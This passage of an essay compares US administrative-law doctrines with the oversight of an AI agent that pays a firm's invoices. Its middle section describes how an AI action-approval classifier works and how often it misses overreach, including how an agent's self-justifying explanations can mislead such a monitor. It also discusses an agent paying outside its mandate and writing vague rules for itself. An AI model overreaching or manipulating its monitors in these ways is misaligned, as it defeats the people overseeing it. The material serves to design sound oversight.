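The emergency row is the most likely to grow, as the good-cause exception did. Its strict end date and one-use limit are there to stop an exception made for a stock shortage in March from becoming the normal limit by June. If the company needs the row every month, the mandate is probably too narrow, and a larger change through the finance director would be more honest.

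These figures are guesses for one invented firm. A company whose agent makes 500 small purchases a day would want software to decide on nearly all individual actions, perhaps using questions like those of OpenShell's prover, and people to decide on changes to the rules. It should set the questions before the agent makes any requests. If it lets the agent's requests change the questions, it will face the same problem again in deciding which changes to allow.

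### Whether the approver holds the power

While the accounts manager is on holiday, her deputy handles the queue of requests. The company's rules let him spend up to €1,500, but he approves the agent's request for a limit of €2,400, and the software records an approval by an authorised user. Blycha and colleagues describe this gap between a technical approval and a valid one. The property law maxim that nobody can give what he does not have fits the deputy's position well. An employee who may not pay a €2,400 bill himself should not be able to let an agent pay one every day.

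The maxim needs some care, because the power to spend money is different from the power to set someone else's limit, and many firms deliberately separate the two. An auditor may help to set payment limits without being able to pay anyone, and the finance director could expressly allow the deputy to approve limits of up to €2,500 while the deputy's own spending limit stays at €1,500. The decision therefore depends on whether the deputy has the power to grant what the agent has asked for. Where the mandate is silent, it is safer to assume that he can grant no more than he could do himself. The finance director can give him wider power by putting it in writing.

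Seniority alone does not give someone the authority to approve an agent's request. Heinzerling argues that White House review rests on the doubtful assumption that when Congress gives a decision to an agency, it also means to give it to the president and his aides. Supporters of presidential control would answer that someone elected should direct the agencies, which is a serious argument about government but less clearly one about what a given statute says. Companies often make the same assumption. The head of sales outranks the accounts manager, so a request he has approved looks official, but he has no authority over supplier payments unless somebody gave it to him.

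Some requests need more than one approver because no single person holds all the powers involved. For example, an agent might ask to read staff expense claims so that it can match them to supplier invoices, when the accounts manager controls the invoices and the personnel manager controls the claims. Both managers have to agree, and someone should also consider what the agent could do with both sets of records together. Another agent can approve a request only within the authority that people have given it.

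Software can check most of this if the company gives it a list of approvers and what each may grant. The monitor would check what the deputy may grant before applying his approval. For a lasting change, it could require him to log in again, so that nobody else could approve it from his unlocked computer. In the August case, it would leave the limit at €2,000 and forward the request to the finance director, even if the timber supplier is waiting and she is certain to agree.

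## Reviewing whether an act or an approval was within the mandate

In April, a supplier bills the furniture maker €1,800 for 60 tins of varnish. The warehouse has recorded 40 tins as delivered and expects the other 20 in ten days. The agent pays the full amount. Its mandate covers goods that the company "ordered and received" and reserves prepayment for the finance director, so the agent seems to have paid €600 too much. But the agent argued in its log that the company had received part of the order and the rest was on its way. By May the 20 tins still haven't come. The company's outside accountant, who takes no part in paying or approving anything, reviews the payment and first has to decide whose reading of "received" counts.

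### Who reads an unclear mandate

For forty years, American courts often let the public agency settle such doubts. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, a court that found a statute silent or ambiguous had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the court would have read it differently. The doctrine was most controversial where the ambiguity concerned the agency's own power, the issue in the Supreme Court's *City of Arlington v. Federal Communications Commission* (2013).

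Federal law required local governments to decide applications for wireless antennas and towers "within a reasonable period of time". The FCC ruled that this normally meant 90 days for adding an antenna to an existing tower and 150 days for any other application. Two Texas cities objected that Congress had not authorised the FCC to interpret that provision.

Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, held that courts should defer even on this question. He argued that there is no real line between an agency's power and how it uses that power. Suppose a statute lets an agency stop carriers from imposing unreasonable conditions on access, and the agency rules that any internet fee above $25 a month is unreasonable. One can describe this as a claim to a new power over prices or as an ordinary application of the word "unreasonable". If courts deferred only on applications, challengers would call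 every dispute a question of power. Some worried that agencies would be judging the limits of their own power, and Scalia answered that courts should strictly enforce the limits a statute does contain.

Chief Justice Roberts, in a dissent joined by two colleagues, wrote that courts defer to an agency only because Congress has given it authority to interpret a provision. A court must therefore first determine for itself whether Congress did so. Otherwise the agency would "decide when it is in charge".

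Eleven years later, Roberts wrote the majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which overruled *Chevron*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Roberts added that an ambiguity about an agency's own power is perhaps where giving way to the agency is "least appropriate". A judge may still find that the best reading of a statute leaves the agency a choice, for instance because Congress used a word such as "appropriate". The court then fixes the boundaries of that choice and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Hickman and Wildermuth conclude that whether a court defers now depends on the wording of the delegation instead of on ambiguity. A company can draft an agent's mandate with this in mind. If the text lets the agent pay "on whichever day it judges convenient before the due date", a reviewer should not overrule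 its choice of day.

*Loper Bright* also removes much of the difficulty that Scalia described, because a reviewer who decides every question of meaning afresh does not have to sort those questions into two kinds. Paying for missing tins could be described as claiming a new power to prepay or as applying "received" generously, but the accountant doesn't have to choose between the two. He reads "received" together with the clause that reserves prepayment, and concludes that the goods must be in the warehouse.

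Unlike a court, a company can ask the author of a mandate what she meant. If the finance director says in May that she always meant to include goods in transit, that helps with future payments, but it is weak evidence of what the text allowed in April, because she may be granting a new power and backdating it. American courts find official readings of a statute most useful when the officials adopted them around the time it was enacted and have kept to them since. Similarly, an explanation the director gave in January, before any dispute arose, deserves more weight than one she gives in May.

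### Whether the agent's own reading counts

Under *Loper Bright*, an agency's view can still inform a court, particularly where it rests on facts the agency knows well. Its weight depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. Similarly, the furniture maker's agent has read every invoice and delivery note for months, and may know that this supplier calls an order "complete" when the last pallet leaves the factory. Scalia also had a point about predictability when he warned that thirteen appeals courts would reach conflicting answers. Two accountants might also disagree about what "received" means, while the agent would at least apply one reading to every invoice.

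An agent's consistent reading of a clause is weaker evidence of what the clause means than a reading officials have kept to for decades, which many people have usually had a chance to question. An agent that reads a clause the same way 500 times may just be repeating one mistake, and the next version of its model may read the clause differently. A supplier's email may even have suggested the reading. The accountant should therefore verify any facts in the agent's view, but give that view no weight in deciding what the mandate permits.

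The same caution applies to rules that the agent writes for itself. In 1997, Justice Scalia wrote a unanimous opinion telling courts to accept an agency's reading of its own ambiguous rules unless it was plainly wrong. Cass's *Fixing Deference* recounts that Scalia later complained to Justice Thomas about this "terrible decision". The main objection is that someone who both writes a rule and decides what it means can write it vaguely and choose later what it covers. Suppose the agent saved a working rule to treat scheduled deliveries as received "if the supplier is reliable". If the accountant accepted the agent's view of who is reliable, the agent could prepay almost any supplier.

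### How closely to look

Most of an agent's acts raise no question about its authority. For example, it may pay a bill on Tuesday instead of Thursday, or process the timber invoices before those for screws. A reviewer who remade all these choices would be doing the agent's job. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, illustrates a more lenient standard with a 1936 case about bookkeeping rules the FCC had imposed on telephone companies. Justice Cardozo wrote that a court could overturn unwise or burdensome rules only if they were so far from sound accounting that they expressed a whim rather than a judgement.

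Judges examine an agency's reasons more closely under the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977, the US Department of Transportation required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, expecting manufacturers to choose airbags for 60 per cent of them. By 1981, manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, and owners could easily and permanently detach most of these belts. The department's safety agency decided that the rule might bring little benefit while costing about $1 billion, and cancelled it. The Court found this reasoning inadequate, partly because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags.

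Under the opinion, a decision is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. The Court also held that an agency must give reasons when it abandons a settled policy.

Lawyers disagree about how demanding this test should be. Bolinder thinks courts should uphold any decision that is reasonable and reasonably explained, but only after deciding, without deference, that the agency had the power to make it. A court that merges the two steps may excuse a lack of power because the act was sensible. A reviewer would be tempted to excuse the varnish payment this way, since the supplier had always delivered and the sum was small.

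The accountant might use these standards:

| Question | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the mandate grant this kind of act? | Decide afresh | Does "received" include tins in transit? |
| Could this approver grant it? | Decide afresh | Could the accounts manager allow a prepayment? |
| Are the recorded facts true? | Check records that the agent cannot edit | How many tins reached the warehouse? |
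| Was a choice within the mandate acceptable? | Ask whether a sensible delegate could have made it | Paying on Tuesday instead of Thursday |
| Was there a good case for a wider permission? | Look hard at the approver's reasons | Raising the invoice limit to €2,200 |

The standard for reviewing facts is stricter than the one courts use. Courts usually accept a government agency's findings if evidence supports them, partly because the agency has already heard the witnesses. The accountant can read a delivery record in a minute, so he has no reason to rely on the AI agent's account.

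### Reasons given at the time

A delegate can invent reasons for a decision after making it. The Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) concerned managers of a utility company who bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. They would receive only what they had paid, plus 4 per cent interest. In its order, the Commission based this decision on principles of fairness that courts had already established.

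The Court found that courts had established no such principle. The Commission then argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule. That may have been a better argument, but the Commission had not based its order on it, and the Court would judge the order only on the grounds in the record. Congress had given the decision to the Commission, so the judges could not supply a judgement that the Commission had never made.

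Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that this rule is unusual, because courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and appeals courts uphold lower courts that reached the right result for the wrong reason. The rule can also look like a formality. After the case went back, the Commission reached the same result with recast reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1947.

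A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any payment in seconds, so an explanation an AI agent gives in May is poor evidence of why it paid in April. The software should store the agent's reason before each payment, somewhere the agent cannot edit it.

The accountant doesn't need to apply the rule to everything. If the agent cited the wrong clause for a payment that another clause plainly allows, he can let the payment stand, because he can establish the mandate and the facts himself. But an approval of a wider permission depends on the approver's judgement. If the accounts manager raised the limit to €2,200 because she believed timber prices had risen, and they had not, she has to decide again. The accountant cannot uphold her decision because a higher limit also spares her some interruptions.

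The stated reason must also be the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Secretary of Commerce said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The record showed that he had wanted the question well before that, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court thought the evidence could have supported asking the question, but it sent the matter back because the official reason appeared contrived. The accountant can similarly compare the accounts manager's written reason with her messages. If she wrote "timber prices" but her messages show her telling the agent to request a higher limit before she went on holiday, her written reason is not the real one.

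This comparison is less reliable for the agent itself. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so an agent's written reason may leave out what led to the payment.

### A classifier that judges consent

Software already does some of this reviewing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a classifier, a model that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions before they run. Actions that only read information, and edits to files within the project, normally go ahead without it. The classifier generally checks commands, web requests, calls to outside services and requests to start subagents, unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule.

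The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because the software removes the agent's explanations and the tools' output. Its instructions are to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them, and the classifier should treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order.

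The first stage is a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier re-examines the same material, reasoning step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on actions from its own employees' sessions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
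| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the system usable, but it lets through more of what it should stop. The 17 per cent is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

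When overreach is rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if the classifier has a low rate of false alarms. Suppose ten of every 10,000 actions overreach. The classifier would stop about eight of them and miss two, but it would also block about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. Anthropic's design copes with this by giving the agent a reason for each block, so that it can look for a safer way to do the work. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to a person, or ends the session if nobody is there.

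In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user had told the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier did not check whether that approval covered the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The evidence is a handful of errors from one company, but it suggests that judging the extent of consent is harder than spotting danger. Anthropic's later experiment, in which its classifier blocked 89 per cent of planted commands, is weaker evidence on this point because those commands were plainly dangerous.

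Delegation makes consent even harder to judge. The first agent's instructions look like the user's to a classifier monitoring a subagent, so every task seems authorised. Anthropic therefore also checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's request is still visible.

### Whether the reviewer should see the agent's reasons

Unlike courts, which require reasons, Anthropic withholds the agent's reasons from its classifier, because an agent could cause a bad decision by writing that "the user implicitly approved this earlier." The classifier missed more overreaching actions when it was also given the agent's messages and the tools' results. Withholding the user's messages along with these produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. With the agent's messages and the tools' results withheld, the classifier cannot tell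 whether an agent that cancels a particular job looked up the job's number or made it up.

Judges also hear persuasive explanations from people with an interest in the result, but they have months to consider them and an opposing lawyer to point out the flaws. The classifier has a few seconds and no opposing argument to weigh against the explanation.

Separating the questions as Bolinder does reduces the conflict. The agent's reasons often matter in judging whether a choice within the mandate was sensible, but how well it argues for a payment does not affect whether the mandate covers it. The accountant can therefore decide the question of authority from the mandate, the payment and the delivery record, and read the agent's explanation only afterwards. In the varnish case, he would find the payment outside the mandate before reading that the supplier had never missed a delivery.

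The explanation may contain a fact that does affect authority, such as a telephone call in which the finance director agreed to this prepayment. The accountant should ask her whether she agreed, because the agent's report of the call doesn't grant permission. He should also get the delivery record directly from the warehouse, without the agent's summary. If the reviewer is a model, it could receive only the quantities and dates, which leaves little room for a supplier to plant instructions.

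### What court review changes

Agencies win more often when courts defer to them. Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won 71 per cent overall, but the rate was 77 per cent where the court applied *Chevron*, 56 per cent where it gave the agency's view only some weight, and 39 per cent where it decided the question afresh.

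The standard probably does not explain that whole gap. Judges chose which standard to apply, and they may have been more willing to decide the question themselves when the agency's reading already looked weak. In *To the Chevron Station*, Schuck and Elliott (1990) compared appeals court decisions from before and after the 1984 case. The share that upheld the agency rose from about 71 to 81 per cent, a much smaller difference, although Schuck and Elliott counted all kinds of decisions, not only disputes about interpretation.

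*Loper Bright* might lower agencies' success in court again. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), the Congressional Research Service expected the ruling to matter more in the lower courts than in the Supreme Court, which had not deferred under *Chevron* since 2016. Counts of wins before and after the ruling will be hard to compare because a new administration took office seven months later and changed many of the positions that agencies defend, and because challengers now choose their cases with the new law in mind. One of the two fishing companies' cases behind *Loper Bright* went back to a court in Rhode Island, which upheld the same rule again in 2025. Bolinder discusses that opinion as an example of the temptation to mix the two steps.

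An agency that loses in court does not always change its decision. Schuck and Elliott found that when courts sent decisions back, the challengers eventually obtained major changes in about 40 per cent of cases. According to a later Justice Department brief, the Secretary of Transportation adopted a new requirement for automatic protection after *State Farm*, phased in from September 1986, but the Commission in *Chenery* changed only its reasons. A company that sends an approval back can likewise expect the same approval to return fairly often, with a better explanation.

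These figures cover only disputes that reached a judgment. People rarely sue over a plainly lawful rule, and an agency with a hopeless case may settle or withdraw. A 71 per cent win rate therefore does not mean that 29 per cent of an agency's decisions were unlawful. The share could be far lower or higher among the decisions that nobody challenged.

The accountant has the same problem if he checks only the payments that someone complains about, because nobody would have mentioned the varnish if the tins had arrived on time. He can avoid this by also checking payments at random. The agent makes about 120 payments in six months. If ten of them were outside the mandate, a random sample of 30 would miss all ten only about one time in twenty. If only one were, the sample would miss it three times in four, so sampling is much more likely to detect repeated breaches than a rare mistake.

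### Undoing, sending back, suspending and ratifying

American law directs courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, but they also have other remedies. A court may send a decision back to the agency to give proper reasons, and sometimes leaves a flawed rule in force in the meantime if the agency can probably fix it and cancelling it would cause disruption. It may also suspend a rule while it decides the case.

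With an agent, suspension should usually come first, because the agent may repeat the act many times while people discuss it. The accountant asks the company to block payments on any order that has only partly arrived. He then finds the March working rule about reliable suppliers in the agent's memory and has the company delete it. Because agents tend to repeat an overstep in similar tasks, he also searches for other payments made under the rule and finds three.

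The bank can't recall the varnish payment, so the company has to ask the supplier to return the extra €600. Strictly, the whole €1,800 was outside the mandate, because the agent had to set doubtful invoices aside and couldn't pay part of one. But the company owes €1,200 for the 40 tins anyway, so there is no point in recovering that. A credit from the supplier against the next order would still mean paying in advance, so only the finance director can accept one.

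She can also ratify the payment, which means adopting it afterwards as if she had authorised it. Under American agency law, a principal must know the important facts when she ratifies, and must accept the whole transaction. She can't ratify if later events would make that unfair to the other side. She must also have the power to do the act herself when she ratifies it. In 1994, the Supreme Court dismissed an appeal that the Federal Election Commission had filed without authority, because the Solicitor General, who did have the authority, approved the filing only after the deadline had passed.

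Legislatures also ratify unauthorised acts. In 1906, Congress approved tariffs that the president had collected in the Philippines without authority, and the Supreme Court accepted the ratification the following year. The EU did something similar for Europol's stored data. Ratification is useful when an unauthorised act turned out well or would be expensive to reverse, but ratifying often would make the mandate's limits optional. The furniture maker should record that each ratification covers only one payment, and keep a count of ratifications. If the finance director ratifies three payments for missing goods in two months, she should consider changing the mandate openly.

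### Past approvals as precedent

While searching the log, the accountant finds that the accounts manager approved a similar payment in February, for the full price of an order of screws that had only partly arrived. The agent cited that approval when it paid for the varnish.

Public agencies often develop policy through individual decisions. Lawyers widely read the 1947 *Chenery* ruling as allowing this unless a statute forbids it. Lawson and Postell (2023) argue against that reading in *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*, and Bolinder reports that they consider it a serious overreading of the case. Whether or not they are right, a company has good reason to be wary of making policy this way, because repeated approvals can become a rule that nobody decided to make.

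The accounts manager had no power to give the February approval, because the mandate reserves prepayment to the finance director. Sending it back to the accounts manager for better reasons would not fix this. The finance director has to decide whether to ratify that payment as well, and any ratification will cover only the screws. Although the February approval gave the agent no authority, it is still relevant to blame, because it gave the agent's users some reason to think the practice was acceptable.

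A reviewer's ruling on what a clause means can reasonably guide later cases. The accountant writes down that "received" means goods recorded in the warehouse, describes the facts of the varnish order and gives his reasons. The agent and any later reviewer should follow the ruling on similar facts. A reviewer who departs from it should explain why, much as *State Farm* requires of an agency that changes course. If the finance director wants the agent to pay for goods in transit, she can rewrite the clause, and the accountant's ruling will no longer apply.

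## Renewing, narrowing and withdrawing a mandate

The furniture maker's mandate ends on 30 June. In mid-June, the finance director can renew it, change it or let it lapse. By then the agent has paid about 120 invoices, nearly all of them correctly. But timber costs more than it did in January, and the agent holds permissions that nobody had thought of when she first signed. If she took the quickest option, changing the end date to 31 December and signing again, she would approve those permissions without having considered them or the higher prices.

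### Powers that outlast their reasons

In *Delegation and Time*, Adler and Walker (2020) argue that debates about delegation neglect the time between the grant of a power and its use. A legislature may sensibly grant a broad power to deal with the problems it knows, and decades later an agency may use that power on a problem none of those legislators had heard of. The agency may still be acting within its statute, but no recent majority has chosen the result. In a reply, Pierce (2020) shares this concern and extends it to the president. He thinks President Trump used the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 in ways that Congress never contemplated and would not support today.

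Adler and Walker want Congress to put expiry dates on more programmes, so that it has to reauthorise them regularly. Adler explained on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that a permanent law stays in force if legislators do nothing, which lets them avoid an uncomfortable vote. They have more reason to act if the law will lapse without one. He suggests that this is why even recent Congresses, which passed little else of substance, renewed farm programmes and the Export-Import Bank.

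In the earlier example of pollution policy, the president could hold policy at 70 by vetoing any correction, because the statute had no end date. If the statute expired and policy fell back to 10, a veto would leave him without most of what he wanted, and he would have to bargain again.

The finance director can change her mandate without anyone's consent, so she has no veto to overcome. An expiry date helps her simply by making her reread a text she would otherwise ignore. Adler and Walker concede that in some fields the drawbacks of compulsory renewal may outweigh the benefits.

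### Expiry dates without consequences

Congress sets expiry dates on many funding authorisations and often lets them pass without renewing the authorisations. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counts 1,447 that expired before the start of fiscal year 2026. Congress still provided $494 billion for 2026 in connection with 512 of them. Another 308 authorisations were due to expire during the year. The number of expired authorisations was 1,118 in 2022, so it grew by 29 per cent in four years.

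Agencies could still spend the $494 billion lawfully, because an authorisation of appropriations mainly guides the committees that decide on spending, and the law that creates a programme is often permanent. House and Senate rules may block money for a programme whose authorisation has expired, but Congress has often waived them. Missing the date therefore has little consequence for legislators. The furniture maker would be in the same position if its software sent a reminder on 30 June and the agent kept paying invoices in July.

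### Section 702

Congress takes the expiry date of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act more seriously. The section lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners they reasonably believe to be abroad. American communications companies must help, and the agencies do not need a court order for each target. The agencies also obtain messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and the FBI can search part of the collection for an American's name or telephone number.

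The power has had two time limits, one set by Congress and one by a court. Every year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the programme's purposes to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. They also submit rules for choosing targets, searching the data and protecting information about Americans. The court reviews these rules and the agencies' compliance record, hears from an outside adviser whose arguments the government must answer, and can demand changes before it approves another year.

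Congress set the longer deadlines. It renewed Section 702 for five years in 2012 without changing it, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff report, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). In 2018 it renewed the section again but required separate rules for searches. In April 2024 it renewed the section for only two years, and CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) counts 56 changes in that renewal. The FBI now needs approval from a supervisor or lawyer before it searches for an American. But the 2024 law also extended the programme to drug trafficking and to more kinds of company, so a renewal can widen a power as well as restrain it.

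Between April 2024 and April 2025, 98.66 per cent of the FBI's recorded searches for Americans followed the rules. Justice Department lawyers audited all the recorded searches. The number of these searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025.

Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* explains why both figures are incomplete. A filter in an FBI system let staff pull up particular Americans' communications without the FBI counting this as a search. The Justice Department learned of the filter in August 2024, and the FBI disabled it in early 2025. Nobody had approved, counted or audited those searches. The board's staff reply that the privacy risk was probably minimal, because the filter mostly returned results that an earlier, recorded search had already found. That may be right, but the true total and the true compliance rate are still unknown. The article argues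 for a warrant requirement, but the figures are incomplete whether or not one accepts that view.

The two-year renewal of Section 702 ran until April 2026. Congress moved the deadline to 12 June, but the House failed to pass an extension on 11 June. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) also describes a collapse in Democratic support after President Trump chose a loyalist as temporary head of the intelligence office. Section 702 then lapsed for the first time since Congress enacted it in 2008.

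Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders, and the instructions to companies that depend on them, stay in force until they expire. Until then, the court still oversees collection and the companies are still protected from lawsuits. The current orders run until 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. In November, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the section, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that it was still lapsed in early December.

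This is mixed evidence for Adler and Walker. The deadline meant supporters of the power needed a new majority to keep it, and in June they failed to get one. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic, told Sledge in November that he had never felt so close to real reform. But six months after the lapse, Congress had neither renewed the power nor clearly given it up. The nine months of continued collection prevented a sudden loss of intelligence, but probably also made the June deadline easier to miss.

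### Renewal and extension

Unlike many extensions by Congress, the court's yearly review is a real renewal, because the judges have the past year's record in front of them and can refuse. A person who cannot realistically refuse is only extending the mandate. If nobody but the agent can pay the furniture maker's bills on 1 July, the finance director will sign whatever renewal she is given.

Section 702 is a useful model here because the government can fall back on individual court orders if that authority lapses. The furniture maker could similarly let the agent keep preparing payments after 30 June but require a person to approve each one. That would be tedious for the accounts office, but suppliers would still be paid, and the finance director could take two weeks to decide.

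Renewal is also harder to oppose when it is bundled with something else. Some supporters of Section 702 hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which would make it hard for legislators to oppose the surveillance power without opposing the whole bill. A company does something similar when it lets an agent's mandate renew automatically as one line in a software contract.

The design of the form she signs can make either result more likely. FBI staff once had to exclude Section 702 data from a general search if they had no grounds for looking at it, and many searched it inadvertently. In summer 2021, the FBI changed its systems so that staff had to choose to include the data. Searches for Americans fell from 3,171,012 in the first half of the year to 223,041 in the second. The new default doesn't account for the whole fall, because almost all of the searches in the first half came from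 one user's large batches, run to find victims of a Russian cyber threat. Still, it removed a common cause of accidental searches with almost no drawback. The finance director's renewal form should likewise start from the permissions she granted in January and make her add each later one, instead of listing everything the agent now has and leaving her to cross things out.

### Leases and a budget

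Permissions can also expire within minutes. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose that an agent hold only a small set of permissions at all times and borrow others on leases that expire automatically. The agent's owner limits what it may borrow, much like the furniture maker's ceiling. In their example, the agent can hold read permission for up to 60 minutes and write permission for up to 20.

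Borrowed permissions cost units from a budget for every minute the agent holds them, whether or not it uses them. The cost per minute has three parts:

- **Power:** reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administrative control as 9.
- **Dangerous combinations:** an agent must never combine untrusted material, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. Having one of these multiplies the cost by 1.5 and having two multiplies it by 3. The software refuses the third at any price.
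- **Repetition:** recent requests, including refused ones, make the next one dearer. The surcharge halves every 30 minutes.

Suppose a programming agent has to repair public code that will not build, and it has already read untrusted public comments. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute, so the agent uses 9 units in the six minutes it takes to find the fault. It then borrows permission to write as well. This raises the power to 1 + 3 = 4 and the multiplier to 3, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 units a minute, and the surcharge for a second request raises that to about 14. The agent uses 84 units in the next six minutes and then returns both permissions. The job uses 93 units in total, compared with 240 if the agent had borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes at the outset.

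The new part of the proposal is that the software shows the agent these costs before it chooses a tool. This could help, because in a test with 544 scenarios cited by Parkinson and colleagues, 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time.

The budget also sets a firm limit even if the agent doesn't cooperate. It holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so the agent can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in any hour unless the owner grants more. Since the charge for a permission is never less than its power, 900 units are enough for at most five write permissions for the full hour. Subagents share their parent's budget, so ten of them cannot use ten times as much. Like the ceiling, the budget fails if the agent can get around the software that enforces it, for instance by using a password someone left in a tool.

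Parkinson and colleagues report no experimental results. They chose the figures to illustrate the model, and they say their short simulation should not be read as empirical evidence. An agent might ignore the costs, or save units by leaving work unfinished. They suggest testing this by comparing agents that see no costs, agents told only to use as little permission as possible, agents that see costs, and agents that see costs and also face an enforced budget.

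Leases suit some of the furniture maker's permissions better than others. A twenty-minute lease is sensible for correcting a delivery record, but an agent needs only a second to send money to the wrong place. Parkinson and colleagues accept that their budget limits exposure, not harm, and they would forbid irreversible acts or require approval each time. The limits on payments therefore have to stay even if every other permission becomes a lease.

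### Measuring drift before renewal

Before the finance director decides, the outside accountant prepares a ledger of the agent's permissions.

| Entry | Permissions | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted in January | Read the invoices mailbox, order records, delivery records and bank statement; send, schedule and cancel transfers to listed suppliers; set invoices aside; message the accounts office; record a reason for each payment | +10 | 10 |
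| Added since | Read stock counts, the price list, the contracts folder, staff expense claims and the timber supplier's website; export payment lists; email suppliers; correct delivery records; make emergency payments | +9 | 19 |
| Removed since | Emergency payments, which ended after seven days | −1 | 18 |
| Unused for 90 days | Cancel transfers; read stock counts, the price list, the contracts folder, expense claims and the timber supplier's website; export payment lists | −7 | 11 |

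The agent has 18 permissions in June, 80 per cent more than in January. If she drops the seven unused ones, the renewed mandate starts with 11. That is only one more than the January baseline, but two of the 11 are new and one of the original ten is gone. An agent that lost eight permissions and gained eight others would have the same total but a different job. The accountant should therefore report additions and removals separately, along with changes in limits, such as the rise from €2,000 to €2,200 an invoice.

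The approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the granted permissions the agent still uses. Suppose the agent asked for 12 new permissions and got nine, or 75 per cent. Most of the requests may have been good, or the approvers may have been lenient. If, by June, the agent had not used six of the nine for three months, that would suggest the approvers gave lasting permissions for temporary needs, when a lease or a single approval would have been enough.

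The accountant then takes 30 payments at random and compares each with the purpose written in January, which was to pay genuine debts for goods and services that the company ordered and received. He must use January's text because a check against the current rules cannot detect whether those rules have drifted from it. If two of the 30 fail, the failure rate among all 120 payments could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent. That range is too wide to establish a precise trend, but two failures are enough to justify looking for a common cause.

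He should draw the sample from the bank's statement, not the agent's log. The FBI's compliance rate covered only the searches its systems had counted, and a log can likewise miss a payment that reached the bank by another route. If the statement shows 123 payments and the log shows 120, the three missing payments matter more than anything in the sample.

Frequent use does not prove that a permission is safe. The agent has corrected delivery records 14 times since March, so that permission easily passes the 90-day test, but it also lets the agent alter the evidence that others use to check its payments. Parkinson and colleagues also distinguish need from safety, treating repeated borrowing as evidence of need that should start a review. The finance director replaces this permission with one to suggest corrections, which a warehouse worker accepts or rejects. The total number of permissions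 is still 11, but this change reduces the risk more than removing the price list does.

### Permissions for rare emergencies

One of the seven unused permissions lets the agent cancel a scheduled transfer. Nobody has needed it since February because nothing has gone wrong. Withdrawing every permission that has gone unused for 90 days would remove this safeguard, and could also remove permissions the company needs only once a year, such as the one to pay its insurer.

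An AI agent may need a permission but leave it unused because the procedure for using it is too slow. DOJ OIG (2025), a report by the Justice Department's inspector general, described a similar concern among FBI and department staff, who feared that the fall in searches meant FBI agents were not running searches they should have run. Staff mentioned the paperwork and the fear of punishment for a mistake.

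A safeguard can also go unused because people ignore it. From 2018, the FBI needed a court order before reading the results of certain searches for evidence of ordinary crime. By September 2023 it had never applied for one, although the government had reported a handful of cases in which the law required an order. A reviewer who looked only at the number of applications might have concluded that the rule was unnecessary.

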